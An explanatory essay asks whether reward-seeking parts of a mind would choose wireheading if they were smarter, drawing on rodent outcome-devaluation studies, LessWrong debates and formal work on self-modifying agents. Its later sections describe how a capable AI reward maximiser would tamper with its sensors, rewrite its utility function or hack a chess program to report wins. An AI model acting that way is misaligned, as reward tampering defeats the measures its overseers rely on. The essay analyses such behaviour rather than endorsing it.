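# Would the reward-seeking parts of a mind choose wireheading if they were smarter?

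## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Wireheading means raising one's own reward signal directly, without bringing about the things that normally cause it. Suppose a woman on a diet sees a plate of cookies and feels an unwanted urge to eat one. Some part of her brain has learned from earlier cookies that eating them is rewarding, and it moves her toward the plate whatever she thinks about her weight. Now suppose a surgeon could implant an electrode that, at the press of a button, triggered exactly the same signal in her brain as eating a cookie. If the part of her behind the urge is after that signal, the button should work at least as well as the cookie. But a craving for a cookie doesn't feel anything like a craving for an electrode, and dieters don't seek out this kind of surgery.

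One explanation for why people crave cookies but not wireheading is that the part of the brain behind the craving isn't smart enough to know about electrodes. On this view, it seeks reward and pursues cookies because it has never encountered a better source, and a smarter version of it would choose wireheading. The claim is about reward-driven subsystems, which are parts of a mind that learn from reward and need not be conscious or able to plan. It doesn't address what the whole person would choose.

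The idea of wireheading goes back to a 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) describes how a rat in the experiment pushed a bar that sent current into the reward center of its own brain. Writers now use the word more broadly. Brian Tomasik (2014) applies it to any faking of reward signals, including by a drug that happens to mimic the brain's natural signals.

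### How a reinforcement learner works

Reinforcement learning is learning what to do from rewards and penalties, without a teacher who demonstrates the right action. Engineers build programs that learn this way, and much animal learning seems to fit the same description. The claim about wireheading uses terms from reinforcement learning, and it's hard to assess without knowing the parts of a reinforcement learning system.

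The reward signal is the number (in a program) or the brain signal (in an animal) that a learning process uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour. It need not be pleasant, so "the most reward" does not mean "the most pleasure". Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, pointed out in *Are wireheads happy?* (2010) that neuroscientists had begun to separate "wanting" from "liking", two things that usually go together. Wireheaded people and animals get upset when someone takes the wire away, which shows that they want it strongly but not that they enjoy it.

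The value function is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation, an action or a thought. Reward that comes later usually counts for less. If the rewards to come are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, the value to be estimated is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A learner corrects this estimate with the reward prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward expected. In the simplest case, with a single reward and nothing after it, the rule is

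error = r − V, and then new V = V + α × error,

where V is the current estimate and α sets the speed of learning. Say a cookie gives a reward of 10, the learner starts with no expectation at all, and α is one half. The first cookie produces an error of 10 and lifts the estimate to 5. The second produces an error of 5 and lifts it to 7.5, the third lifts it to 8.75, and after a few dozen cookies the estimate sits at 10 and the error is practically nil. At that point the cookie is as rewarding as ever but teaches nothing. If the bakery changes its recipe for the worse, the error turns negative and the estimate falls.

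Value also spreads to earlier events that predict a reward. The sight of the plate acquires value because it comes before the cookie, and then the smell from the kitchen acquires value because it comes before the sight of the plate. Tomasik gives the example of a crayfish that learns to avoid the part of its tank where it keeps getting shocked. Chains of such associations can produce quite complicated behaviour. The crayfish and the dieter's brain end up with values attached to places, sights and actions. The reward signal helped to set those values, but it doesn't follow that any of them is a value placed on the signal itself, and much of the dispute is about this inference.

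The learner described so far has no world-model. A world-model is a learned account of what leads to what, which a system can use to predict the results of its actions. Model-free learning stores a value for each action instead of using a world-model. Model-based planning chooses actions by predicting their outcomes with a world-model and judging those outcomes. Suppose the dieter hears on the radio that her favourite bakery has burned down. Her model-free habit of turning left at the corner to get there keeps its old value until she has turned left a few times and found no cookies. If she plans with a world-model, she can work out in advance that there are no cookies to the left, and stay home.

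The same difference determines how each of them could discover an electrode. A model-free learner that has never pressed the button has no basis for giving the press a high value, and reading about the button would not change that. But if it presses once by accident, and the current gives a reward of 100 where a cookie gives 10, the rule above raises the button's value from 0 to 50, five times the highest value the cookie can reach. A planner could discover the button's effect without pressing it, by learning some neurology and following the causal chain from button to signal. Its world-model lets it foresee that the button will produce the signal, but does not determine whether it ranks that outcome above the others.

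### The argument in four steps

People tend to assert the claim in passing, and it has no standard statement. Reconstructed as an argument, it runs:

1. The subsystem wants reward.
2. Wireheading gives the most reward.
3. Only ignorance stops the subsystem from choosing wireheading.
4. So a smarter version of the subsystem would endorse wireheading.

A similar argument came up earlier on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. Tyler (2009), in *Ben G on reinforcement-learning and the wirehead problem*, disagreed with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had described reward-seeking in a way that made such systems prone to wireheading. Tim Tyler saw no logical reason why a reinforcement learner should ever come to believe that its goal was to maximise its reward signal. Curt Welch replied that it would believe this once it was smart and educated enough to know what it was. He said that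 such a learner takes its goals to be "secondary reinforcers", things it has learned to predict as good because they led to reward in the past. In his view, most humans don't know that they are reinforcement learners, which is one reason they don't wirehead, while machines that understood themselves and had the means always would. Welch was talking about whole robots and whole people, but the four-step argument applies the same reasoning to an unconscious part of a person. That is a harder case, because a part may not be able to understand anything.

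The claim that a subsystem *wants reward* can mean two things. It can mean that the subsystem's behaviour drifts, over time, toward whatever has brought reward. Any working reinforcement learner does that, so on this reading the premise is true but not very interesting. Or it can mean that the subsystem represents reward as an outcome and picks actions in order to get it. The argument needs this stronger reading, because only something that is aiming at reward can be ignorant of the best way to get it. If the subsystem only stores a high value for cookies, the premise is false and the argument doesn't apply. Similarly, gold stars may teach a child to love reading, so that she reads under the covers at night even though she earns no stars for it. The essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* uses "desire" broadly, for whatever leads an agent to do one thing rather than another when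 both are open to it, including desires that are unconscious or that the person disowns. By that standard the dieter's urge is a desire. But the essay also keeps to the slogan "Utility ≠ Reward", meaning that what an agent wants can differ from the signal that trained it, so calling the urge a desire doesn't settle what it is a desire for.

The premise that *wireheading gives the most reward* is nearly true by definition for an ideal wire. Welch imagined such a wire, a single modification that gives constant reward until death with nothing further to do. He dismissed drugs because they are a short-term fix. Real wires may be worse, because the current may lose its effect or the user may neglect to eat. Whether wireheading gives the most reward then depends on how much future rewards count. For example, one option might be a wire that gives 100 units of reward a day but kills its user after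 three days, and the other a daily cookie that gives 10 units indefinitely. With a daily discount factor of 0.9, the wire comes to 271 and the cookies to 100. With a factor of 0.99, the wire comes to 297 and the cookies to 1,000. Intelligence doesn't determine the discount factor, so two equally smart reward-maximisers could disagree about this particular wire. A defender of the argument can reply that a clever enough system would build a safer wire, which seems fair, but then the premise is about wires nobody has made yet.

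The claim that *only ignorance* prevents wireheading is too strong. Welch himself noted that people can't perform brain surgery on themselves and that pain puts them off cutting themselves open to try. Someone who believes the argument can set these practical barriers aside by supposing that the button is already installed and painless. Tomasik suggests an obstacle that is harder to remove. Stressing that he is speculating, he says agents may fail to wirehead either because they are too dumb to know how or because they are smart enough to see that it would defeat their current goals. The premise covers only the first reason. If agents can also abstain for the second, a subsystem's failure to wirehead is no evidence that it would do so if it knew more.

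Tyler offered humans as an example because he thought they are reinforcement learners and not all of them will wirehead themselves. This is weaker than it looks as an answer to the claim about subsystems. When a person who knows about the electrode turns it down, the refusal comes from the whole person, including their concern for their family and their plans. The part behind the cookie urge may have pushed toward accepting and been outweighed, or the question may never have reached it in a form it could respond to. The refusal alone doesn't show which of these happened.

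Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion needs an account of what *a smarter version* of a subsystem would be. More speed or memory would let a model-free learner estimate its values more accurately, but it would still have no information about buttons it hadn't pressed. To predict the effects of wireheading before trying it, the learner would need a world-model and some way of ranking the model's predictions. Adding these is closer to building a new agent around the subsystem than to educating it, and the builder has to decide what the new agent ranks highly. If the builder makes it rank futures by reward, it will presumably approve of wireheading, but that preference will come from the builder's choice.

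*Superintelligence and wireheading* points out a related ambiguity in "smarter." The essay imagines an agent made of modules and asks what would happen if some of them became superintelligent. It then notes its own assumption that each module would get better at what it was *supposed* to do. A module could instead get better at its literal goal, the quantity it happens to increase, which may be different. Tomasik, making another point, gives the example of the neural circuit that makes sugar taste good, which can't distinguish sugar from a convincing artificial sweetener. If the circuit's job is to detect sugar, a smarter version would stop responding to the sweetener, and presumably to an electrode as well. If its goal is to produce the sweet signal, a smarter version would still respond to both. The four-step argument relies on the second version being the smarter one, but nothing in the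 original circuit obviously settles this.

### Urges and preferences

The claim belongs to a wider argument on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, from 2009 to 2011 over whether unconscious motives are a person's real preferences. Alexander's *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* (2009) looked at akrasia, the experience of acting against one's own judgment, using the example of a drinker who says he wants to stop. According to what Alexander called the Naive Theory, the drinker really wants to stop, but an unconscious force hijacks his actions. According to the Cynic's Theory, he really wants the whiskey, and his conscious mind talks about stopping because other people like to hear it. Alexander argued that the two theories describe the same facts. In both, the unconscious mind determines what the drinker does, and the conscious mind determines what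 he says he wants. The theories differ only over which of the two deserves the name "real" and our sympathy. Alexander sided with the conscious mind because he considered it potentially rational, responsive to morality and capable of experience.

Some people on the forum were unwilling to dismiss the unconscious. At the end of 2009, in *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, Wei Dai asked whose preferences to extract from a mind with a conscious and an unconscious part, and sketched a toy mind in which the unconscious part, rather than the conscious one, has reason to oppose wireheading. Alexander returned to the subject in July 2011 and proposed tests for distinguishing a preference from a mere urge.

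The four-step argument is unusual in this dispute because it combines the Cynic's view that the unconscious part has a real preference with the claim that this part is badly informed about how to satisfy it. If Alexander was right that urges aren't preferences at all, the unconscious part has no preference to be badly informed about. If real minds are anything like Wei Dai's toy mind, the unconscious does have preferences, but for things other than reward.

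### Discovering the wire, choosing it, and being right to

Much of the confusion about the claim comes from treating three questions as one: whether a smarter system would discover that it could wirehead, whether it would choose to, and whether it would be right to.

To discover wireheading, a system needs a world-model good enough to include its own reward machinery, and more intelligence plausibly brings this sooner or later. Choosing it also depends on how the system ranks outcomes. A pharmacologist can know exactly how heroin acts on the brain, have some within reach, and not take it. Welch thought a learner that knew what it was would understand wireheading, but he called it "a more complex question" whether it would fall prey to it. A few paragraphs later he answered yes, without qualification, because such machines are built to seek reward. Tyler replied that a machine that took its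 purpose to be collecting gold would, on learning how it worked, regard wireheading as a terrible way to get gold. He thought that saying it would discover its true purpose to be pleasure assumed the point at issue. Tyler seems to be right about the logic. Knowing that a signal shaped you is a belief about your history, and it takes a further premise to turn that belief into an aim. Real learners might supply that premise by coming to care about the signal once they know of it, but one would have to study them to find out.

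Whether a smarter subsystem would choose wireheading is a separate question from whether it would be right to. An addict can choose the drug every time it's offered while believing, perhaps correctly, that each choice is a mistake. So even a proof that every sufficiently clever subsystem would choose wireheading would only predict what such subsystems do. To show that people who refuse are missing something, one would also have to show that the subsystem chooses wireheading because it has noticed a fact the rest of us overlooked, and not simply because it likes reward more than we do. The word "endorse" in the argument's last step obscures this difference. It can mean either that the smarter system would choose wireheading or that it would have good reason to, and the argument's premises bear on at most the first.

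## What reward-driven systems in the brain learn

The four-step argument works only if a subsystem represents reward as an outcome and picks actions to get it. The simplest learner that could produce a craving does neither. It keeps one number for each action and, after an action is rewarded, moves that action's number a fraction α of the way toward the reward. Researchers apply this rule to people as well as animals. For example, *Decisions bias future choices by modifying hippocampal associative memories* fits six models based on it to human choices.

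Suppose a hungry rat presses a lever for food pellets, each pellet gives a reward of 1, α is 0.5, and the lever's value starts at 0. The first pellet raises the value to 0.5 and the second raises it to 0.75. The rat then eats some of the same pellets away from the lever, falls ill, and from then on finds them disgusting. The lever's value is still 0.75, because the rule changes it only when the rat presses and something follows, so habit still drives the rat to work for food it would spit out. If the next press brings a disgusting pellet with a reward of −1, the value falls to −0.125, and a second such press lowers it to about −0.56. A planner could infer, without pressing again, that the lever now leads to food it finds disgusting.

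Reward set the value at 0.75, and only further rewards or penalties will change it. But the learner has stored only a number attached to a lever, with no representation of the pellet or the reward signal.

A defender of the premise could reasonably reply that the number is an estimate of reward, and the rat tends toward the action with the highest estimate, so in effect it chooses the most rewarding option it knows of. As long as the food stays the same, following the stored number and choosing the most rewarding known option produce the same behaviour. They lead to different behaviour when the food changes and the stored number doesn't.

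### Spoiling the reward

Psychologists have run this test, called outcome devaluation, for more than forty years. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them a second type whether they pressed or not. The researchers then gave one group an aversion to the food it had earned and the other group an aversion to the free food. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again, but pressing no longer produced food.

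The test had to leave out the food, because if the lever had delivered pellets, the rats could have learned by the slow rule that pressing now led to something nasty. Without pellets, a stored value of 0.75 would fall to 0.375 after one press and about 0.19 after two in both groups. A rat relying only on stored values should therefore press equally often whichever food had been spoiled. But the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the others. A later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a stronger aversion in one group couldn't explain the difference.

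So these rats relied on more than stored values. They connected the lever with a particular food and took into account what had since happened to that food. This seems to support the view that animals pursue outcomes, although the outcome here was a type of food. In further experiments, the connection stopped controlling whether the animal pressed the lever once the animal had had enough practice.

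### Habits and plans

Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), collected the results of many such experiments and proposed that the brain runs two systems for choosing actions. One stores values, as in the rule above. It produces habits, and it depends on the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives dopamine. The other, which psychologists call goal-directed, looks ahead through a tree of possible actions and consequences. It depends on a network that includes the prefrontal cortex. The findings they had to explain were these:

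| Condition | Does spoiling the food reduce lever pressing? |
|---|---|
| Moderate training | Yes |
| Extensive training, one action and one food | No |
| Extensive training, two actions and two foods | Yes |
| Extensive training, damage to the dorsolateral striatum or its dopamine supply | Yes |
| Moderate training, damage to the prelimbic cortex (part of the rat's prefrontal cortex) | No |

The last two rows are the best evidence that planning and habit depend on separate systems, because damage to one brain area removes habits but spares planning, and damage to the other has the opposite effect.

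Daw and colleagues suggested that the brain uses whichever system is more certain of its estimate. Early in training, the planner is more certain because a single experience immediately changes its estimates for every action that leads up to it. Stored values take longer to become accurate, since each is built partly from other stored values that may still be wrong. But planning accumulates errors with every step, so after long practice at a simple task the stored value becomes more reliable. With two actions and two foods, the rat has less experience with each, so the planner remains more certain.

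They also wrote that the two systems pursue identical rational ends. This describes what the computation is good for, and doesn't show that the habit system itself represents reward as a goal. A habit approximates the answer a perfect planner would give but takes less computation, which explains why evolution might have kept it. Similarly, a kitchen timer helps a cook boil an egg well, but the timer has no goal that knowing a better method would help it reach.

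A recent experiment shows the drawback of this arrangement. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, trained mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. One group spent two days on the final training schedule, and the other, overtrained group spent seven. Before one test session each mouse drank its fill of the flavour it had worked for, and before another it drank its fill of the other flavour. The less-trained mice pressed much less after filling up on the flavour they had earned, while the overtrained mice pressed about the same in both sessions. The researchers then reversed the rule, so that the drink arrived by itself every 20 seconds and any press restarted the wait. The overtrained mice pressed more than the others and so got fewer drinks.

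The information that the habit system failed to use was apparently available elsewhere in the same brain. When Manusky and colleagues suppressed the dorsolateral striatum in overtrained mice, the animals became sensitive again to both the spoiled flavour and the reversed rule, under which pressing delayed the drink. Daw and colleagues cite similar work in rats, in which disabling another frontal area, the infralimbic cortex, brought old habits back under the planner's control. Someone who holds the four-step argument can call the habit system's failure the stupidity that the argument describes, since the system doesn't take the delay into account. But ignorance usually means lacking a fact that would change what one does, and the habit system had no way of using facts about flavours or levers held elsewhere in the brain. Its stored values change only through another press and its result.

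Even planners don't always correct themselves at once. For some actions, rats respond to a food's devaluation only if they have already tasted it in its less attractive state, which psychologists call incentive learning. The usual explanation is that the planner learns the food's lower value only through tasting. Daw and colleagues thought instead that tasting makes the planner's existing estimate more certain, which helps it override the habit. They predicted that animals without a working habit system wouldn't need the taste. On either account, the planner's choices depend on the quality of the values in its world-model.

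The evidence from people is also much weaker than the evidence from rodents. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports three preregistered experiments in which some participants received three days of extra training on a key that raised their chance of a reward. When pressing began to lower the chance instead, they cut back just as much as participants with less training. Studies that make the reward less desirable have given inconsistent results. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue that some apparent human habits in these studies may be goal-directed, because participants still partly wanted the reward. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, found that the results of two tests for habits under time pressure did not agree. We therefore can't safely assume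 that the dieter's urge is a habit like the overtrained rat's. It may not be a learned action at all, since the sight of the plate triggers it.

### The salt lever

Animals also respond to cues in ways they never learned as a means to an end. A dog salivates at a bell that comes before food, and it would do so even if salivating did nothing to bring the food. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, define Pavlovian responses as those triggered directly by a cue that predicts an event, whatever effect the responses have on that event. The animal learns what each cue predicts, but evolution supplied the response. Dayan and Seymour, in *Values and actions in aversion*, call such responses powerful but inflexible, and describe them as an alternative to the demanding process of learning what to do.

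For a long time, most computational accounts assumed that Pavlovian learning also relied on stored values, attached to a cue such as a bell rather than to an action such as pressing a lever. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, gave the best-known reason to doubt this. They fitted rats with a tube into the mouth. Whenever a certain metal lever slid out of the wall, accompanied by a sound, the rats then received a squirt of salt solution about three times as salty as seawater. A lever on the opposite wall came before a squirt of sugar solution, and a third lever predicted nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but when the salt lever appeared they turned away and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

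After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of sodium shortage. None of the rats had ever been short of salt. The next day the levers came out again, but no liquid followed. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went up to it and within seconds were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour toward the sugar lever didn't change, and they still ignored the third lever. Several days later, with their sodium levels restored, the rats partly went back to disliking the salt lever, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution since the day of the shortage.

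Stored values can't explain this result. Every squirt of salt had been unpleasant, so the lever's stored value was negative, and nothing had happened since to correct it. The result counts against even the weak reading of the premise, that behaviour merely drifts toward whatever has brought reward, because these rats ran toward something that had brought them only disgust.

Robinson and Berridge explain the reversal with a formula from Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. Leaving out events further in the future, it gives the pull of a cue as

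pull = r + log κ,

where r is what the animal has learned about the cue and κ depends on the present state of its brain and body. In the state in which the animal learned, κ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the pull equals the learned value. If r is −1 and a salt shortage raises κ to 10, the pull becomes about 1.3 (with natural logarithms), and the rat approaches. For this to fit the experiment, κ has to rise for the salt lever and stay put for the sugar lever. The brain must therefore keep some record of which lever goes with which taste.

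*Reward Bases* describes one simple way to do that, in which the brain learns a separate value for each type of reward and weights those values by the body's needs. If the salt lever has a salt value of 1 and a sugar value of 0, the sugar lever has the opposite, and the weight on salt is −1 in a healthy rat and +1 in a depleted one, then the salt lever's total value goes from −1 to +1 as soon as the rat is depleted. The rat doesn't have to look ahead or learn anything new for this to happen, and the sugar lever's value stays the same.

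Dayan and Berridge prefer to call the salt result "model-based" because they think the rat draws on a memory of how the salt tasted. But the rats weren't planning in the sense of choosing an action for its outcome, since the lever wasn't salty and gnawing it had never produced salt. In some earlier studies, rats newly hungry for salt failed to perform actions that would have got them salt until they had tasted it in that state, although other studies found that they would press a lever they had learned to associate with it. Apparently, a system that can't plan can revalue a cue in a situation where a planner with an out-of-date model gets the cue's value wrong.

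This partly supports the claim about wireheading by showing that an unconscious subsystem can contain more than a table of numbers. If the rat's brain stores a memory of saltiness and uses it, the subsystem has something like an object for its "wanting" (the researchers use quotation marks to distinguish it from enjoyment). But that object is salt, and the rat could behave as it did without representing its own reward signal. The signal itself seems to depend on how much salt the body needs. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that when rats with normal sodium levels tasted a salty solution, their dopamine neurons fired less than usual. In depleted rats, the same taste produced larger peaks than sugar did. Similarly, Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) found in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* that a food cue released less dopamine in rats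 that had eaten their fill, even before they had experienced the cue with the unwanted food again.

### Alexander's buttons

Scott Alexander reached a similar view of human urges without relying on rat experiments. In a July 2011 post, he argued that the unconscious has tendencies but not preferences. On his account, a preference steers the world toward some state and continues to do so when circumstances change. He compared urges to tornadoes. Tornadoes destroy towns, but no one would think they want to, even if some weather pattern drove them toward towns more often than chance. He raised the matter because critics of his earlier post, including the economist Robin Hanson, had urged a fair compromise between conscious and unconscious interests, and he thought that one can't bargain with something that has no interests.

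Alexander offered three tests, imagining himself as a dieter tempted by a cookie. If the cookie were gone and a red button would teleport another from the shop into his stomach, he said he would feel no urge to press it. He would press a green button that removed his urge to eat cookies without hesitation, even though it would make him less likely to eat one. If someone took the cookie away and distracted him until he forgot about it, he would not be angry when he remembered. By contrast, a boy who wants to be an astronaut would press a button that made him one, refuse a button that took the wish away, and be furious if a distraction made him miss the application deadline.

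This is a convincing description of how cravings feel, but a weaker argument against the claim about wireheading. The claim already predicts the red button result, because a button that teleports cookies is about as unfamiliar to the unconscious part as an electrode. Training wouldn't settle the matter either. If the dieter pressed the button a few times and enjoyed the results, the button would gain a value of its own by the ordinary rule, and she would start to feel an urge when she saw it. That would show only that a button can become a trigger, as a plate of cookies can. One would then have to spoil the cookies and see whether the urge to press survived, as in the rat experiment.

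The green button has a different problem. The conscious dieter decides whether to press it, and she already dislikes the urge. Her willingness to get rid of the urge doesn't show whether it would protect itself if it somehow had control of her hand. As for the distraction test, a reader of Alexander's post pointed out that a machine built only to make paperclips wouldn't be upset if a supernova destroyed some of its factories, even though it would still have a preference about paperclips. Humans may have evolved anger at frustrated goals to show to other humans, in which case its absence proves little.

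Alexander's tests fit what the experiments found about stored values, but they couldn't have established it. The main evidence against the habit system having reward as its goal comes from the animals that kept working for food they no longer wanted.

### A cleverer unconscious

Some readers of the 2011 post objected that Alexander had treated the unconscious as one thing, when it includes many processes, some of them far from stupid. One reader noted that unconscious processes select which thoughts reach awareness, and argued that they may capture a person's ethics better than the conscious mind does, since people who recoil from a horrible conclusion of their moral theory revise the theory to match. Another suggested that addicts' difficulty checking themselves into rehab may be a sign that their unconscious looks ahead. One reply was that rehab is unpleasant for a long time and its benefit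 comes much later, which is enough to deter a system that steeply discounts the future.

Michael Vassar had raised the objection a year earlier in a comment on *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents* (Alexander 2010), saying that some unconscious systems aren't agents at all, while others are agents in the sense that animals are. A view of this kind has academic support from the psychologist John Bargh, who defends a "Selfish Goal" model. In this model, goals can operate unconsciously and steer a person's thinking and behaviour toward their own completion, whether or not this serves the person as a whole.

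The objection seems right. Even the rat has at least three systems that respond to reward in different ways, and only one of them behaves like a tornado. If some unconscious parts of a person do pursue goals, Alexander's argument doesn't rule them out. But this gives only limited support to the claim about wireheading, which requires a part that pursues *reward*. A goal in Bargh's sense is completed by reaching some end state, which could be anything from winning an argument to finishing a meal, so the unconscious could be sophisticated without pursuing its own reward signal.

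*A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* gives the clearest example of an unconscious that is both sophisticated and uninterested in reward. Wei Dai imagined a mind with two parts. The unconscious part (the master) wants health, sex, status and power. The conscious part (the slave) wants pleasure, the absence of pain, and whatever else the unconscious part has made it want. The unconscious part can't move the body, so it controls the conscious part by giving it pleasure and pain and by changing its values, and the conscious part doesn't notice. A number theorist with such a mind believes he loves mathematics for its own sake, but his unconscious gave him that passion as a route to status. It may one day convince him that mathematics is a waste of time and that he should go into politics.

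In the model, the unconscious part of the mind gives the conscious part a direct aversion to wireheading, because a wirehead has little chance of sex, status or power. Such a mind would want pleasure but refuse to be a wirehead, without quite knowing why.

The four-step argument assumes that the unconscious part of the mind seeks reward and would choose wireheading if it understood the option, while the conscious person holds it back. Wei Dai's model reverses these roles: the conscious part seeks reward, and the unconscious part gives out reward to control it. A smarter unconscious part would presumably guard against wireheading more carefully, because it would lose that control if the conscious part could reward itself. If either part could come to see wireheading as a neglected opportunity, it would be the conscious part, after learning where its aversion to wireheading came from.

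There are good reasons to doubt that human minds work this way. One commenter objected that if the unconscious controlled pain, it would switch pain off whenever that served its interests, and torture wouldn't hurt. He thought evolution was a better candidate for the master, with the whole brain as its servant. He also doubted that a status-seeker would instil a passion for mathematics, and suspected that such passions are side effects of a general tendency to become absorbed in whatever one's society encourages. Another commenter said that too few people gain status from mathematics to explain how much talent goes into it. Wei Dai himself said that the model ignores akrasia completely. It leaves out the dieter who reaches for food against her own judgment, the case that the claim about wireheading was meant to explain.

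## What changes when a reward-seeking system can plan

A system that runs on habit, like the overtrained rat's, can't work out in advance what an electrode would do. The four-step argument concerns a smarter version of the system that could make that prediction. This would require adding something to the habit, and "smarter" could refer to several different additions.

The smallest addition is better prediction of reward. This wouldn't help a learner predict the reward from a button it has never pressed, so it could still find the button only by accident. Tomasik gives the example of a light-seeking robot that ends up pressed against a lightbulb forever. He expects simple learners that get stuck this way to accomplish little of importance.

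A world-model is a larger addition, but even a very good model of levers, pellets and laboratories can leave out the system's own reward machinery. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) says that the theory of reinforcement learning assumes the mechanism that provides reward lies outside the agent's environment. A planner whose model includes that assumption could know the whole laboratory in detail and never consider the cable running into its own skull. To foresee wireheading, it also needs a model of itself that includes the path from the button to the reward signal.

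The system could also look further ahead, which we can reasonably count as intelligence. But how much it cares about the future depends on its discount factor, which intelligence doesn't set. A planner with a discount factor of 0.5 might predict next year's events perfectly and give them almost no weight.

### A world-model still needs a ranking rule

Suppose we give the rat a world-model that predicts two futures. In one, the rat presses a lever and eats pellets every day. In the other, it lies still with a current running into its brain. To choose between them, the rat needs a rule for deciding which is better, and the value of 0.75 it stored for the lever doesn't provide one.

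We could have the rat score each future by counting the pellets in it, by adding up the reward signal it would register, or by adding up the values it has already stored for the situations in that future. All three rules fit what the rat did in training, because pellets and signals came together and the stored values rose with both. The rules give different results only when something separates the pellets from the signal, such as a wire that triggers the signal directly.

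The upgrade that uses the stored values may be the most faithful, since the old system had nothing else. A rat with this upgrade would give no value to the wire until it had experienced the wire.

A learner that understood its own training might come to value the reward signal, depending on how it learns. Better planning alone doesn't determine whether it would. Researchers who study planning usually take a ranking rule as given and work out what it leads to.

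### Three planners that can change their own values

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that can, with each action, also replace its own utility function, the rule it uses to score how things are going from 0 to 1. Let h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on be the history of events up to each coming day. Let u be the agent's current utility function, and let u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on be the functions it would hold after today's action, tomorrow's action and so on.

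A future-reward agent, which the paper calls hedonistic, scores each day by the function it will hold by then:

expected value of u₁(h₁) + γu₂(h₂) + γ²u₃(h₃) + …

A current-value agent, which the paper calls realistic, scores every day by the function it holds now:

expected value of u(h₁) + γu(h₂) + γ²u(h₃) + …

The current-value agent also predicts its later actions correctly, accounting for how a change to its values would change what it does. The paper's third agent, the ignorant agent, uses the same sum but predicts its later actions as if it would keep choosing the way it does now.

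Everitt and colleagues proved a theorem about each agent. For the future-reward agent, no plan beats switching to a utility function that gives every possible history a score of 1. The total is then 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it rewrite its utility function by typing a command. After typing the command, the agent gets a perfect score whatever happens on the board.

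The ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself because, whatever change it makes, it predicts the same future actions and scores them in the same way. It may therefore ruin itself by accident. The name is slightly misleading because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, an agent could have a world-model that includes self-modification and still rank plans by this rule. It would know about self-modification but not use that knowledge, like the rat whose habit system didn't use what the rest of its brain had learned about the food.

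A current-value agent makes only harmless changes. The proof starts with an agent that already has the best way of choosing actions, as judged by u. If the agent adopted a new way that did worse after some observation it might make, its predicted total would fall. It could avoid this by changing nothing, so it doesn't adopt the new way, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. The chess agent would foresee that its altered self would play badly, so it would leave its utility function alone. Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of such agents is nearly a tautology. They also assume that the agent knows in advance what each self-modification would do.

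The theorem covers changes to the utility function but not changes to the observations that the function scores, and the paper uses the word "wireheading" only for tampering with those observations or with the incoming reward. If the chess agent's utility function returns the latest reward it has received, the agent has no reason to rewrite the function, but it has a strong reason to hack the chess program and make it report wins. So a current-value agent can still wirehead if its current values are about the reward signal. To know whether a planner would wirehead, we need to know what its values are about as well as whether it uses its present values or its future ones.

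The difference between valuing a signal and valuing the world is the subject of a companion paper by Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. They compare two ways of scoring an action:

reward maximiser: sum of P(state | action) × P(reward | state) × reward

utility agent: sum of P(state | action) × u(state)

A reward maximiser that plays chess might receive 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If it is moderately intelligent, it is expected to try to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one will alter its sensors to report the maximum reward. A utility agent gains nothing by faking the reward, because its formula doesn't contain the reward.

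A made-up example shows why intelligence has this effect. If the player wins 60% of its games and loses the rest, its average reward is 0.2. If it spends a game tampering with its sensor, it loses the game, but the sensor registers 1 if the tampering works and −1 if it fails. A player whose tampering works 30% of the time expects a reward of −0.4 from tampering, so it plays chess. A player whose tampering works 90% of the time expects 0.8, so it tampers. The two players rank outcomes the same way and differ only in ability. A utility agent scores tampering at −1 at every skill level, because tampering always loses the game.

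If a system already ranks futures by the reward it will register, a lack of knowledge or skill may be all that keeps it from wireheading. This is the part of the four-step argument that is sound.

### The wire in numbers

A simple example, again with invented numbers, shows how the future-reward agent and the current-value agent choose differently. An agent can keep finding food, which gives a reward of 1 a day, or connect itself to a permanent wire that registers 10 a day. Once connected, it never looks for food again, but something keeps it alive. The daily discount factor is 0.9, so a constant daily reward is worth ten times its daily amount in total.

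The future-reward agent compares 100 for the wire with 10 for the food and takes the wire. The current-value agent, whose present values are about food, counts 0 for the wire and 10 for the food, and refuses the wire. The two agents can agree about every fact, so teaching them more neurology wouldn't settle their disagreement. Both know that the wire would register 10 a day, that they would stop looking for food and that they wouldn't mind.

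An ignorant agent with the same taste for food would predict that it would keep eating after connecting the wire, so it would count 10 either way and might or might not connect it. The current-value agent would also be indifferent if the wire really did leave its behaviour unchanged, because its only objection to the wire is that it would miss meals.

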